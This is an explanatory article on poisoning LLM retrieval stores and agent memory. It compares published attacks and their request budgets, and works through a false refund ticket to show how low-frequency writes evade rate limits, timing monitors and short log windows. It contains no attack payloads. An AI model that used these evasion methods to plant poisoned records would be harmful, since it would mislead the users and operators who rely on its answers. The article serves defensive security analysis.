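# Rate limits and timing-based detection against low-frequency poisoning of LLM retrieval systems

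## How a retrieval system is poisoned and what its logs record

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches passages from a document store for each query, and a large language model (LLM) answers from them. A company can use RAG to supply its current price list or returns policy to a model without retraining the model, and many support assistants, workplace search tools and research assistants work this way. However, anyone who can add text to the store can influence the answers that other people get later. Security researchers call it poisoning when someone adds content to a document store, or to an assistant's memory, so that later answers serve the attacker.

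Online services have long used rate limits and timing monitors to contain abuse. A rate limiter caps the number of requests an account may send in a given period, and a timing monitor looks for bursts or rhythms that depart from a baseline of past normal behaviour. These defences work poorly against poisoning, because an attack may need only a handful of added entries, sometimes just one. A low-frequency attack spreads those few requests over time or across several accounts, so they stay within ordinary usage. The evidence still available to a defender depends on which events the system records, which in turn depends on how retrieval works.

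### From document to answer

A retrieval system prepares its documents before anyone asks a question. *Confundo* (2026), a study of poisoning in practical RAG systems, describes how a preprocessing pipeline cuts each document into chunks of bounded size and indexes the chunks rather than the whole document. An embedding model converts each chunk into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents a position in space. Texts with similar meanings get nearby positions, so a question about sending back a kettle is placed near a passage on returns even if the two share almost no words.

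Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out what happens at question time in two steps. The retriever embeds the question Q and gives every stored text T a similarity score,

S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T)),

where f_Q and f_T are the encoders for questions and texts, and Sim is a measure such as the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It keeps the k texts with the highest scores, the top-k. The LLM then receives the question together with those k texts and writes its answer from them.

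A poisoned text therefore has to rank in the top-k for the target question and then lead the model to the attacker's answer. The size of the store gives limited protection. In one store that Zou and colleagues tested, a single false passage would be a negligible fraction of the 2,681,468 clean texts, but if retrieved with k set to five, it would make up a fifth of the retrieved passages. Getting into those five is the hard part. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues found that malicious text never surfaced for natural queries in 11 standard document collections unless it had been adapted for retrieval. After they adapted it, it surfaced almost every time.

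### Agent memory

An LLM agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email or a calendar. Many agents store records of past interactions and later retrieve them as context, so this memory works much like a document store. In the cycle that *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, describes, the agent retrieves stored records relevant to the user's request before a session and then does the task. When the session ends, the memory system writes a new record from the request, the agent's actions and their results. The user does not have to ask for the retrieval or the new record. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial agents, separates memories that users ask an agent to keep from those that the agent saves automatically from conversation.

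In an ordinary document store, an operator can tell a write, which adds a document, from a read, which retrieves one for a query, and can require approval for writes. With agent memory, one chat message may cause both a read at the start of the session and a write at the end. If the message is logged only as a chat request, the operator can't tell from the log that the store has changed.

### Who can write to the store

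Some routes into a retrieval system are open by design. A recruitment system takes in résumés from strangers, and OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, guidance from a software-security foundation, describes an applicant who uploads a résumé with hidden text and whom the screening assistant later recommends. Support tickets are another route if a company adds resolved tickets to its knowledge base. Anyone can send an email to an inbox that an assistant searches. Shared wikis accept edits from every employee, and Wikipedia accepts them from nearly everyone.

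When a system retrieves crawled web pages, still more people can add text to what it reads. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) gave 176 questions to three open research agents, which search the web and write reports. Between 17% and 23% of the URLs the agents retrieved were on platforms such as Reddit and Wikipedia, where the public writes the text. They also caution that research on RAG poisoning mostly assumes the attacker has write access, which is often unrealistic for a proprietary or curated store.

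*MemPoison* (2026) lists three channels for poisoning agent memory: user input, tool output, and messages from other agents. The attacker does not need to talk to the agent. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) shows that outside content can cause assistants to store an invented fact about the user, which can affect later sessions after the original content is gone.

Microsoft (2026) found attempts of this kind outside the laboratory. Over 60 days, its researchers identified 50 distinct prompts in links in email traffic, from 31 companies, that tried to make AI assistants remember the company favourably. Many were embedded in buttons that offered to summarise a web page. Anyone who clicked one sent the prompt from their own account, so a log would record the victim as the author of the write. Microsoft notes that the effectiveness of these attempts varied between assistants and over time.

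Few defences protect the retrieval store. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted 64 works on attacks and 56 on defences by where each attack or defence acts. They found that 42 of the attack works describe poisoning the store before retrieval, but only four of the defence works describe ways to protect it.

### A false refund rule, step by step

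Suppose a retailer runs a support assistant that draws on its help articles and resolved tickets. The retailer allows refunds for 30 days. On 3 March someone with an ordinary customer account files a ticket that states, as if it were settled policy, that refunds are allowed for a year. A staff member closes the ticket, and that night an import job adds it to the knowledge base. For six weeks nobody asks a question similar enough for the system to retrieve the ticket. On 14 April another customer asks about returning a five-month-old kettle. The system retrieves the false rule among its top five passages, and the assistant promises the refund. On 2 June the finance team starts investigating a run of late refunds.

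A rate limiter, a timing monitor, and a content filter, which examines the text itself, could all be placed along this path. Each control uses different parts of the record.

| Event | What a log could hold | Rate limiter uses | Timing monitor uses | Content filter uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker files the ticket | Customer account, time, ticket text | One request | One time stamp | Ticket text |
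| Import job adds it to the store | Job's service account, time, document identifier, source | No customer request to count | A normal nightly run | New document |
| Six weeks of dormancy | Other customers' queries and retrievals | Nothing from the attacker | Nothing from the attacker | Nothing new, unless the operator rescans the store |
| Second customer asks about a return | That customer's account, time, query text | One request | One time stamp | A harmless question |
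| Retriever fetches five passages | Document identifiers and similarity scores | Nothing | Nothing | The passages, if the filter covers them |
| Assistant answers | Answer text and length | Nothing | Response time at most | Answer text |

The rate limiter receives only two requests, six weeks apart and from two unconnected accounts, one of which belongs to an innocent user. The document identifier links the requests, but neither the limiter nor the timing monitor uses it. The attacker might not appear as a user of the assistant. In the setting that Zou and colleagues studied, the attacker cannot query the model, so a limit on chat requests would not detect the attack.

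Whether logs can link a bad answer to a document depends partly on how the operator configures them. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for recording what software does, has fields for the query text and for the retrieved documents with their identifiers and scores, but an operator has to switch them on. The standard also leaves out the text of inputs and outputs by default, for reasons of privacy and storage cost. The default record is roughly the model's name, the number of tokens (the word fragments in which models measure text), the timing of the call and, where available, a conversation identifier. These fields are adequate for a rate limiter or a timing monitor but poor for tracing a bad answer to a document. OWASP instead recommends detailed logs of retrieval activity that nobody can alter afterwards.

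Some memory software does keep such a record. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for agents' memory operations, writes an audit entry for every retrieval, which makes bulk extraction of memories visible after the fact. But a poisoned record that is retrieved once, among the five that a call returns by default, leaves an entry like any other. A retrieval log also identifies only the document. To find the account that filed the ticket, the retailer needs a provenance record of who added the document, when, and from which source. If the import job recorded only its own service account, the retailer can't trace the document back to that account.

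### Three clocks

In the refund case, the attacker wrote the poison on 3 March. The system retrieved it 42 days later, and someone noticed harm 49 days after that. A control that examines requests as they arrive can act either at the write, when nothing has yet gone wrong, or at the retrieval, when the attacker is absent.

Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) write in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that a record in an agent's memory may steer the agent days or weeks after it is written, and that detection that examines a single conversation turn cannot cover both the write and its later effect. David Kasabji, a threat-intelligence specialist interviewed by O'Flaherty (2026) in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, likewise describes a fact planted once that an assistant recalls weeks later, in a conversation that doesn't involve the attacker.

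Log searches also cover a limited period. Microsoft's published sample queries for finding suspicious links cover a week of events, or up to 30 days if the analyst extends them. A 30-day search on 14 April would go back to 15 March and miss the ticket by 12 days. A search on 2 June would go back to 3 May and miss the bad answer as well.

A false rule about a product that customers ask about every hour could take effect the day it arrives, while another might never take effect. Yang and colleagues inserted one poisoned text into a tool's output in an agent's first session, did nothing further, and followed the later sessions. In the memory system A-MEM, some form of the poison entered memory in 99% of runs, was retrieved in 90% of later sessions, and produced the attacker's intended behaviour in 21% of them. In Graphiti, it entered memory in 98% of runs but was retrieved in only 33% of later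 sessions and produced the behaviour in 8%. In other runs of up to 60 sessions, a third system, Letta, still retrieved poison in more than half of the sessions that came over 30 sessions after the write. The number of poisoned writes is therefore a poor measure of harm, and a month without incident after a write is weak evidence that the write was harmless.

### Alerts, errors and rare events

Attack success rate, the usual measure of an attack, is the share of target queries for which the system gives the attacker's intended answer. It covers only those queries, so an attack with a 90% success rate on questions about late refunds may leave every other answer unchanged and barely change the retailer's overall quality figures.

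For detectors the corresponding figure is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless items that a detector flags. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) writes it as Pr(A | ¬I), the probability of an alert given no intrusion. People easily confuse this with the share of alerts that are false, which also depends on how rare attacks are. If b is the share of items that are poisoned, d the share of poisoned items that the detector catches, and f its false-positive rate, then the share of alerts that point to real poison is

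d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b)).

Suppose the retailer's store takes in 100,000 documents a month, ten of them poisoned, and a detector catches 90% of the poisoned documents with a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags nine poisoned documents and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. If the false-positive rate falls to 0.1%, about one alert in twelve is real. For half the alerts to be real, the detector would have to flag only about one harmless document in 11,000.

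*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) argued on these grounds that false alarms limit intrusion detection more than missed attacks do. Progress since then has been modest. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that most machine-learning detectors raise around one false alarm per 100 harmless events, with rare exceptions at one per 1,000. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious use of legitimate system commands. It reports far more false positives than expected and attributes them to the base rate.

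That team still preferred extra false alarms, which human analysts would sort, to missed attacks. This is defensible for the retailer's documents. A thousand alerts a month is about 33 a day, and an analyst who opens the false refund ticket can compare it with the real policy. Timing alerts are harder to sort. A monitor that scores 20,000 accounts once a day produces 600,000 scores in a 30-day month and, at the same 1% false-alarm rate, about 6,000 false alerts. If the attacker's account were also flagged, an analyst who opened the alert would see only one ticket, filed at an ordinary hour.

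## How many requests a poisoning attack needs

An attack's request budget is the number of queries or document additions it needs to succeed. In the refund case, the attacker needed one ticket. In published experiments, the budget ranges from one to several dozen per target. The lowest figures depend on what the attacker knows, what the store already holds, and what the researchers counted as success.

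### Attacks on document stores

PoisonedRAG, which Zou and colleagues first posted in 2024, is the usual starting point. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then adds five texts written for that question. In the harder of the two versions tested, the attacker cannot read the store or query the retriever or the model. The attack succeeded about 90% of the time overall, and 97% on a store of 2.68 million Wikipedia passages. If the system retrieves five texts, the attacker's five can fill the whole context, so the model may never receive a correct passage.

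Each question needs its own texts, so planting false answers to 20 questions would take 100 additions. That is still a small number for an open platform. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could tamper with 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reduced the number of poisoned texts to one per question. They tested their attack, CorruptRAG, with four GPT models on 100 questions from each of three collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. It succeeded on 84% to 98% of questions. The harder version of PoisonedRAG succeeded on 52% to 83% when limited to one text in the same tests.

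Both attacks got their text into the top five for at least 95% of questions, so retrieval does not explain the gap. A lone false text usually shares the context with passages that give the correct answer. PoisonedRAG works best when its texts outnumber those passages, whereas the CorruptRAG text is designed to override them. To write it, the attacker must know the correct answer, which may require asking the system one ordinary question beforehand.

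If the store is small, one write can affect many questions. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) studied a military control system that retrieves three of its 60 rules for each operator command. One added rule reached the model's context for 17 of 20 test commands. The attacker needed write access and knowledge of the embedding model and of how the rules were organised, but did not need to know the commands in advance.

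The 85% figure measures retrieval, because Solanki and colleagues counted a mission as failed once a poisoned rule was in the context, regardless of what the model then decided. The poisoned rule also competed with only 60 other rules, and its lead could be small. For a command to secure all the gates, it scored 0.8436, while the best genuine rule scored 0.8315.

### Attacks on agent memory

An attacker usually cannot add a record to an agent's memory directly and has to get the agent to write it. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that an ordinary user can do this through chat alone if the agent keeps one memory for all its users. If each user has a separate memory, the attacker would first have to take over the victim's account or impersonate the victim.

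The MINJA attack makes an agent substitute one thing for another, for example by answering questions about one hospital patient from a different patient's record. Tests of the attack used 15 attack queries per target on three datasets and 10 on a fourth, after which the agent was asked new questions about the target. The agent produced the intended malicious reasoning for 98.2% of the attack queries and 76.8% of the later questions. The second figure ranged from 57% for swapped patients to 98.9% for swapped products with one shopping agent.

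However, the attacker sends each of the 10 to 15 distinct queries several times, in shorter and shorter versions, until the stored record looks like an ordinary question. In the published algorithm, each shortened version is a separate request to the agent, so it counts towards a rate limit. Dong and colleagues shortened the queries four times for patient swaps and five times for everything else. That makes 60 or 75 requests for 15 queries, and 50 requests for 10. If the attacker also sends the full-length version first, as the paper's illustration of the attack suggests, the totals rise to between 60 and 90.

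*InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs only one message. The paper's main success rate, 76.6%, covers only cases in which the memory system had retrieved the poisoned record. In MemoryOS, the main system studied, this happened for 46.5% of later questions on the topic, so the attack succeeded on 35.6% of those questions overall. In MemGPT, the overall figure was 18.1%. The attacker also needs access to the model's weights to prepare the message. A message prepared on the seven-billion-parameter version of a Qwen model had no effect on the three-billion and 14-billion versions, although preparing it on two sizes at once made it work on both to some degree.

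*MemPoison* also relies on a single message, but its tests used fuller memories, with 2,000 harmless records in each agent at the start. The agents' memory software extracted facts from conversations and rewrote them, which destroys many poisoned messages before they can take effect. One poisoned record still gave success rates of 77% to 95% across three such memory systems and three kinds of agent.

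These rates cover only later questions that contain a trigger, a phrase the attacker chose in advance. The attacker has to get that phrase into the victim's conversation, perhaps by planting it in a web page the agent will read, so the full attack may take a further step not included in the count of one. Success also depends on the model used to select what the agent stores in memory. In Hermes, an open-source agent, the attack succeeded every time with three of the seven models tested. With Claude Opus 4.6 it succeeded 12% of the time, mainly because the agent stored the poisoned record in only a fifth of attempts.

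### The budgets compared

| Attack | Access assumed | Writes or requests | Setting | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, Zou and colleagues | Can add texts; cannot query the retriever or model | 5 texts per question | 2.68 million passages | 97% |
| PoisonedRAG with one text, retested by Zhang and colleagues | Same | 1 text per question | 2.7 to 8.8 million texts | 52–83% |
| CorruptRAG, Zhang and colleagues | Can add texts; knows the correct answer | 1 text per question | 2.7 to 8.8 million texts | 84–98% |
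| Policy rule, Solanki and colleagues | Write access; knows the embedding model and rule categories | 1 rule for all commands | 60 rules | Reached the context for 85% of commands |
| MINJA, Dong and colleagues | Ordinary user of an agent with shared memory | 10–15 queries, or about 50–75 requests | Nearly empty memory, plus 30 or 50 harmless queries | 76.8% on average |
| InjecMEM, Tian and colleagues | Ordinary user with access to the model's weights | 1 message per topic | Memory filled with conversations from 19 domains | 35.6% (MemoryOS), 18.1% (MemGPT) |
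| *MemPoison* | Ordinary user with a local embedding model | 1 message | 2,000 harmless records | 77–95% of questions containing the trigger |

The success rates are not comparable across rows because they measure different things. The budgets are easier to compare, and they show that attackers can often replace requests with preparation. InjecMEM and *MemPoison* both require substantial computation before the attacker contacts the agent. In one version of CorruptRAG, the attacker has a separate LLM redraft the text up to five times, checking each result, before adding anything to the store. Attackers do this work on their own machines or accounts, so the victim's logs contain only the finished document or message.

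### Attacks that need many queries

Copying a document store through its chat interface takes far more requests than poisoning it. Tian and colleagues describe earlier research in which automated programs collect stored passages almost word for word by sending many queries. Each answer can reveal at most the k passages that the system retrieved for it, so copying N documents takes at least N/k queries, even if each document is a single passage and none comes up twice.

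Planting the false refund rule took one ticket, while copying the retailer's store would take many queries. The store takes in 100,000 documents a month. With five passages per answer, copying one month's intake would take at least 20,000 queries, or about 667 a day for 30 days, and copying 1% of it would take at least 200. In practice the numbers would be higher, because popular passages come up repeatedly. If each account could send 20 queries a day, the attacker would need at least 34 accounts to copy the month's intake in 30 days.

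### When a handful is not enough

Many of the memory experiments began with an empty or nearly empty store. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tried a small version of MINJA on a medical-records agent that already had some memories. They sent two attack prompts, then asked for the length of a particular patient's last stay in intensive care, and repeated the test with 50 variants of the attack. When the memory started empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini.

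They then ran the attack with six ordinary records already in memory. Four were general health queries, and two were correctly answered questions about the same patient. Success fell to 6.67%. With a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 53% to zero.

Sending four attack prompts instead of two made no significant difference, but the attack succeeded more often when the agent was set to retrieve more records. With four attack prompts, the success rate on GPT-4o-mini was 6% when the agent retrieved three records, 20% with five, and 38% with ten.

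The test covered only one pair of patients and one question, and it used two to four prompts, far fewer than the 50 to 75 requests that MINJA used. The agent ranked its memories by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, which favours records that name the same patient in similar words. An agent that compares meanings might rank them differently. The result shows that a very small memory attack can fail against very little competition, but the full attack might still succeed.

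Dong and colleagues kept the size of the full attack fixed and raised the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100. The attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on patient swaps, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% on a dataset of swapped medicines and from 98.9% to 97.8% in the online shop.

Attack queries were common in all of these conditions. In the main experiments on these three datasets, Dong and colleagues mixed 15 attack queries with 50 harmless ones, so 23% of the distinct queries were malicious. If each shortening counts as a request, the attacker sent either 60 of 110 requests or 75 of 125, more than half in both cases. Even with 100 harmless queries, the attacker's share of requests would be over a third. On a busy service, the same 75 requests might be mixed with many thousands of others, and the experiments do not show how well MINJA would work there.

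*MemPoison* retested MINJA in memories that already held 2,000 harmless records, with one poisoned record by default. The attack succeeded 6% to 45% of the time when the store kept the text as it arrived, and 1% to 26% when the memory software rewrote it. These rates are well below the original 76.8%, but the retest used both a fuller memory and a smaller attack, so it cannot show how much each contributed to the drop.

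### Why nearby records matter more than store size

It may seem odd that six records nearly stopped one attack while 8.8 million texts did not stop another. The explanation lies in how top-k retrieval works. For a given question, let n be the number of legitimate texts that score higher than the poisoned text. If there is only one poisoned text, the system retrieves it when

n < k.

Nearly all of a million documents on other subjects will score lower, so they leave n unchanged. Two records about the same patient can raise n by two, which leaves the attacker only one place if the agent retrieves three records.

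In the largest store that Zhang and colleagues used, the CorruptRAG text written for a question ranked in the top five for 95% to 99% of questions, depending on the version of the attack. For each of those questions, at most four of the store's 8,841,823 legitimate texts scored higher, or fewer than one in two million.

Once retrieved, the poisoned text still competes with the other passages in the context, but this competition is often weak too. Zhang and colleagues found that for most of 50 questions on an unpoisoned store, fewer than three of the top five passages supported the correct answer. They then added five correct texts for each of 100 target questions, only 500 texts in a store of millions, and retrieved ten passages instead of five. The success rate of one-text PoisonedRAG fell from 69–83% to 1–17%, while CorruptRAG's fell much less, to 72–81%.

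Some of PoisonedRAG's fall in success may be due to the longer list of passages rather than the added texts. CorruptRAG's success, though, stayed about the same when only the number of passages changed, from five to 30.

The medical-records test by Sunil and colleagues also roughly separates the two kinds of competition. With six ordinary records and four attack records, an agent that retrieves ten has nearly its whole memory in the context, so ranking no longer keeps the poison out. Yet the attack succeeded only 38% of the time, compared with 62% when the memory started empty. The remaining difference is probably due to the correct examples, which gave the model a different pattern to follow.

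Competition from similar records may also explain why extra harmless queries reduced MINJA's success unevenly. Dong and colleagues suggest that questions in the patient dataset are short and similarly structured across patients, so a record about one patient can outrank a poisoned record about another. Poisoned records already in memory from an attack on a different target can also lower success, which fell from 50% to 30% for one patient swap and from 86.7% to 70% for one medicine swap.

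Competing records can also accumulate after the attack. In the InjecMEM tests, the memory system retrieved the poisoned record about 61% of the time for the first question on a topic after the injection, but only about 35% of the time on average over the first 50 questions. Tian and colleagues attribute the decline to the growing number of other records on the same topic.

Sunil and colleagues argue that a real hospital system, with millions of records, would be much harder to poison. This follows only if enough of those records concern the patient being targeted, and that number can range from none for someone admitted yesterday to hundreds for a long-standing patient. A trigger phrase lets the attacker avoid competing with ordinary records, because hardly any of them resemble it. In the *MemPoison* tests, the single poisoned record still ranked first for more than 95% of questions with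 the trigger when the number of harmless records increased from 1,000 to 7,000.

The retailer probably has several help articles on how long customers have to return an item, and a false ticket would have to compete with them. It may have nothing on returning a kettle that developed a fault after five months. An attacker who can choose the question will prefer one with little coverage, for which one document may well be enough. The retailer can make these attacks harder by writing clear articles on poorly covered questions, although the CorruptRAG results suggest that this would not stop a text designed to override those articles.

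### What a larger budget gives a defender

An attacker who faces strong competition can add more records, send test queries to see what the system retrieves, or prepare a better text offline. Only the offline preparation adds no requests.

Adding records helps only if they rank high enough to be retrieved. All five PoisonedRAG texts could fit in the top five results. In the medical-records test, the extra attack prompts probably ranked below the genuine records about the patient, so the agent never retrieved them. In a memory of 8,000 harmless records, one copy of the *MemPoison* record was nearly always retrieved first, and with two copies this always happened. MINJA needed more poisoned records to perform comparably.

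Attacks that use more requests give a rate-based defence more to measure. Suppose a typical customer sends the retailer's assistant five requests a day, or 150 in a 30-day month. One extra request raises the monthly total by less than 1%, which no monitor could distinguish from ordinary variation. A MINJA-sized attack of 75 requests raises it by half. If the attacker sends them all in one day, that day's total is 16 times the usual one. A limit of 20 requests a day would not affect a single-request attack, but it would force the attacker to spread the 75 requests over at least four days.

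Spreading an attack over time can also weaken it, because other users keep adding records that compete with the attacker's. Dong and colleagues point out that a MINJA attacker can act immediately before the victim uses the agent, which leaves little time for competing records to arrive. But the attacker would then have to send 50 to 75 requests in a short burst, which rate limits are good at stopping. Sending one request a day would look ordinary, but 75 requests would take two and a half months. An attacker who needs only one document does not face this trade-off.

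## What rate limits stop and what passes beneath them

The design of a rate limiter determines how large a burst gets through and how long a refused user has to wait.

### How a limiter counts

The simplest design is the fixed window. With a limit of 60 requests a minute, the limiter resets each account's count to zero at the start of every minute, adds one for each request, and refuses the 61st. It stores only one number per account, but someone who sends 60 requests in the last second of one minute and 60 in the first second of the next gets 120 through in two seconds.

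A sliding window removes this weakness by counting back from the moment each request arrives. If the account has already made 60 requests in the past 60 seconds, the limiter refuses the new one. This takes more storage because the limiter has to keep the time of each recent request. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025) describes a working example in a service that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The service's servers count the sequences each customer has submitted in the previous 24 hours and compare the total with that customer's limit.

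In a token bucket, each account has a stock of permits, called tokens (unrelated to the word fragments that a model reads). The bucket holds at most B permits and refills at a rate of r per unit of time. When a request arrives a time Δt after the previous one, the limiter first updates the number of permits b:

b ← min(B, b + r·Δt).

If b is now at least one, the limiter admits the request and subtracts one from b; otherwise it refuses the request. Over any period of length t, an account can therefore send at most B + r·t requests. If the bucket can hold 60 permits and refills at one a second, an account that has been idle for a minute can send 60 requests at once and then one a second. If the bucket can hold only one permit, the account can never send faster than one request a second.

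Anthropic limits requests to its Claude models with a token bucket and may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second, according to its *Rate limits* documentation.

### What the limits are for

LLM services apply several limits at once. In late November 2026, an organisation could send Claude Opus 5.5 between 4,000 and 13,000 requests a minute, depending on its usage tier. Separate limits covered the tokens the model read and wrote each minute. Monthly spending caps were $500, $1,000 and $200,000 for the three standard tiers. Customers could also submit large jobs in batches, with a cap of 200,000 to 500,000 requests in the processing queue at one time.

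Anthropic says its rate limits are meant to reduce misuse, manage capacity, avoid accidental overspending and share resources fairly. New customers may start with lower limits as a precaution against fraud. A hundred-word support ticket is too small to matter for any of these purposes.

The limits also apply to each organisation as a whole. If the retailer's assistant ran on Claude, all its customers' questions would count towards the retailer's single allowance, and Anthropic would not separately count those from the customer who filed the false ticket. The retailer would have to set its own limit for each customer.

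OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* recommends rate limits as one remedy for denial of service, runaway bills and the copying of a model through its answers. The recommended limits apply to requests from "a single source entity", so they do not cover a group of accounts that each stay under the limit. OWASP lists poisoning as a separate risk. OWASP (2026) released a new edition of the list in August, which still separates poisoning from unbounded consumption, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

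### Fifteen writes in fifteen days

A limit of 60 requests a minute allows an account 86,400 requests a day. An attacker who adds one document a day for 15 days uses one of those requests each day. The limit would have to fall below one request a day to block any of these additions, but a typical customer of the retailer's assistant sends five a day.

Attackers who query the system before writing to it can stay under the limit just as easily. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) describes an attack that takes six exploratory queries, one write and one query to check the result. If a limiter admitted one request a second, all eight would pass within eight seconds.

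Suppose more generally that an attack needs n writes, that the attacker controls K accounts, and that the limiter allows each account r writes a day. In T days the accounts can make at most K·r·T writes, so the attack takes at least

T ≥ n/(K·r)

days. With n = 15 and r = 1, one account needs 15 days and fifteen accounts need one. If the operator halves r, the attack takes twice as long, unless the attacker doubles the number of accounts.

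This bound ignores bursts, which help the attacker. If every account starts with a full bucket of B permits, the accounts can make K·(B + r·T) writes in T days, and the bound becomes

T ≥ (n/K − B)/r.

When n is no larger than K·B, the attacker does not have to wait. A bucket must be able to hold at least one permit to admit anything, so a single write from an idle account gets through at once, however slowly the bucket refills. The operator could start new accounts with an empty bucket, but then every new customer would have to wait too.

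Rate limits do slow attacks that depend on volume. The table applies the first bound to the retailer, with each account limited to one write and 20 queries a day, and rounds the results up to whole days. The store's monthly intake is again 100,000 documents, and the 2,000 test queries are an invented figure for an attacker who works by trial and error.

| Attack | Requests needed | One account | 15 accounts |
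|---|---|---|---|
| Add one false document | 1 write | 1 day | 1 day |
| Add 15 false documents | 15 writes | 15 days | 1 day |
| Poison a shared memory with a MINJA-sized attack | 75 queries | 4 days | 1 day |
| Probe the assistant by trial and error | 2,000 queries | 100 days | 7 days |
| Flood the store with 1% of a month's intake | 1,000 writes | 1,000 days | 67 days |
| Copy a month's intake | 20,000 queries | 1,000 days | 67 days |

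A thief with one account would need almost three years to copy documents that might be out of date within a year. More accounts would speed up the copying, but the thief would have to obtain and run them all, and each would add to the evidence that a defender could combine. Even against attacks of this kind, operators may want more than a rate limiter. SecureDNA's developers told reviewers that they rely mainly on auditing to stop dictionary attacks, in which someone submits many candidate entries to learn what a database contains. If they detect such an attack, they can revoke the customer's credentials.

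Extra accounts help an attacker only if they all promote the same false answer. In *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) simulated contests in which two or more attackers poisoned the same question, each with a different wrong answer. The harder version of PoisonedRAG succeeded 74% of the time on its own but only 8% of the time in these contests. The strongest method they tested, GASLITE, fell from 87% to 58%. Competition does little to protect the operator, because a rival's answer is also wrong, but it means K in the bound should count only accounts that cooperate.

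### Quotas on writes

A general request limit has to be loose enough for ordinary questions. Customers file tickets much less often, so an operator who counts writes separately can set a far lower limit for them. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) argues that defences against memory poisoning belong at the point where an agent writes to memory, because a poisoned entry can look like an ordinary fact when it first arrives. It also argues that tighter rules on what an agent may store reduce its exposure. A write quota would be one such rule, but *The Price of Safety* (2026) lists only content scans, provenance checks and anomaly scores as write-time defences in its overview of the field.

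Services commonly count write and read requests separately. Anthropic's service for running agents allows 300 requests a minute to create items such as agents and sessions, and 1,200 a minute to read them. The creation limit protects capacity, but it allows 432,000 requests a day, which is too high to stop a poisoning attack.

Suppose the retailer let only one ticket per customer per month into its knowledge base. An attacker with one account would need 14 months to add 15 documents, but an attacker with 15 accounts could add them all on the first day. Customers could still file as many tickets as they liked, because the quota would apply only to the import. The retailer would lose some useful answers, mostly from the tickets of customers who report many problems.

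The quota would have to apply to each ticket's original author, because every ticket enters the store through the import job's service account. A quota on that account would either block the nightly import or let every ticket in.

Rate limits on an agent's memory directly affect the user. An assistant allowed to store only one fact a day won't remember the second thing its user asks it to keep. If it saves facts automatically, a trivial one in the morning could use up the day's limit.

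### Quotas on sources and topics

An operator could instead limit how many documents enter from one source, such as a website or a supplier's feed, or on one topic. If the store accepts at most q new documents a day about returns across all accounts, an attack that needs n such documents takes at least n/q days, however many accounts the attacker uses.

*Big Bird* (2025) measured a similar effect in a system that limits how much websites can learn about a browser's user. Under a tight quota, the damage from an attacker who acted at random rose only from 5.2% to 6.4% when the number of fake sites increased from 5 to 100. Despite the quota, an attacker with complete knowledge of the system caused 29% damage by controlling the ten busiest sites.

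A quota per topic also limits honest authors. If 1% of the retailer's new documents concern returns, about 33 arrive each day. A limit of 33 a day would admit 15 poisoned documents in one day, while a limit of one a day would keep out 97% of the honest ones. A quota per source has the same problem when a manufacturer publishes several hundred manuals at once for a new product range.

A tight quota causes less disruption on a topic that normally receives one new document a month, such as kettles that develop a fault after five months. But attackers are likely to prefer such topics, and any quota that admits the month's one legitimate document would also admit a false one if the attacker submits it first.

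This would also keep the honest document out. An attacker could fill the quota on returns each morning so that the retailer's own correction had to wait. *Cooldown Landmines* (2026) describes a comparable attack on LLM gateways, which pass requests from many customers to shared model services. A customer who stays within their own allowance can exhaust the shared one, and the gateway may keep shutting out other customers after the shared limit has recovered. The retailer could exempt its own staff from the quota, but would then depend on the security of their accounts.

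### The price of an account

Quotas per account are only as strong as the cost of opening another account. Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one party poses as many users. Many services try to make this expensive by requiring a phone number for each account, but Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, show how sharing undermines the price. If a number costs p and can verify m accounts, and each account costs a further c to set up, then K accounts cost

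p·⌈K/m⌉ + c·K,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. If each account needed its own number, the cost would be K·(p + c).

At invented prices of $2 for a phone number that can verify five accounts and 10 cents for each account, fifteen accounts cost $7.50 because they need only three numbers. The retailer might have assumed $31.50, with a separate number for each account. Using published prices for phone verification, Maleki and colleagues found that per-account estimates overstated the attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. They also cite a study of Google accounts in which 58% of the abusive accounts used phone numbers that each supported five or more accounts.

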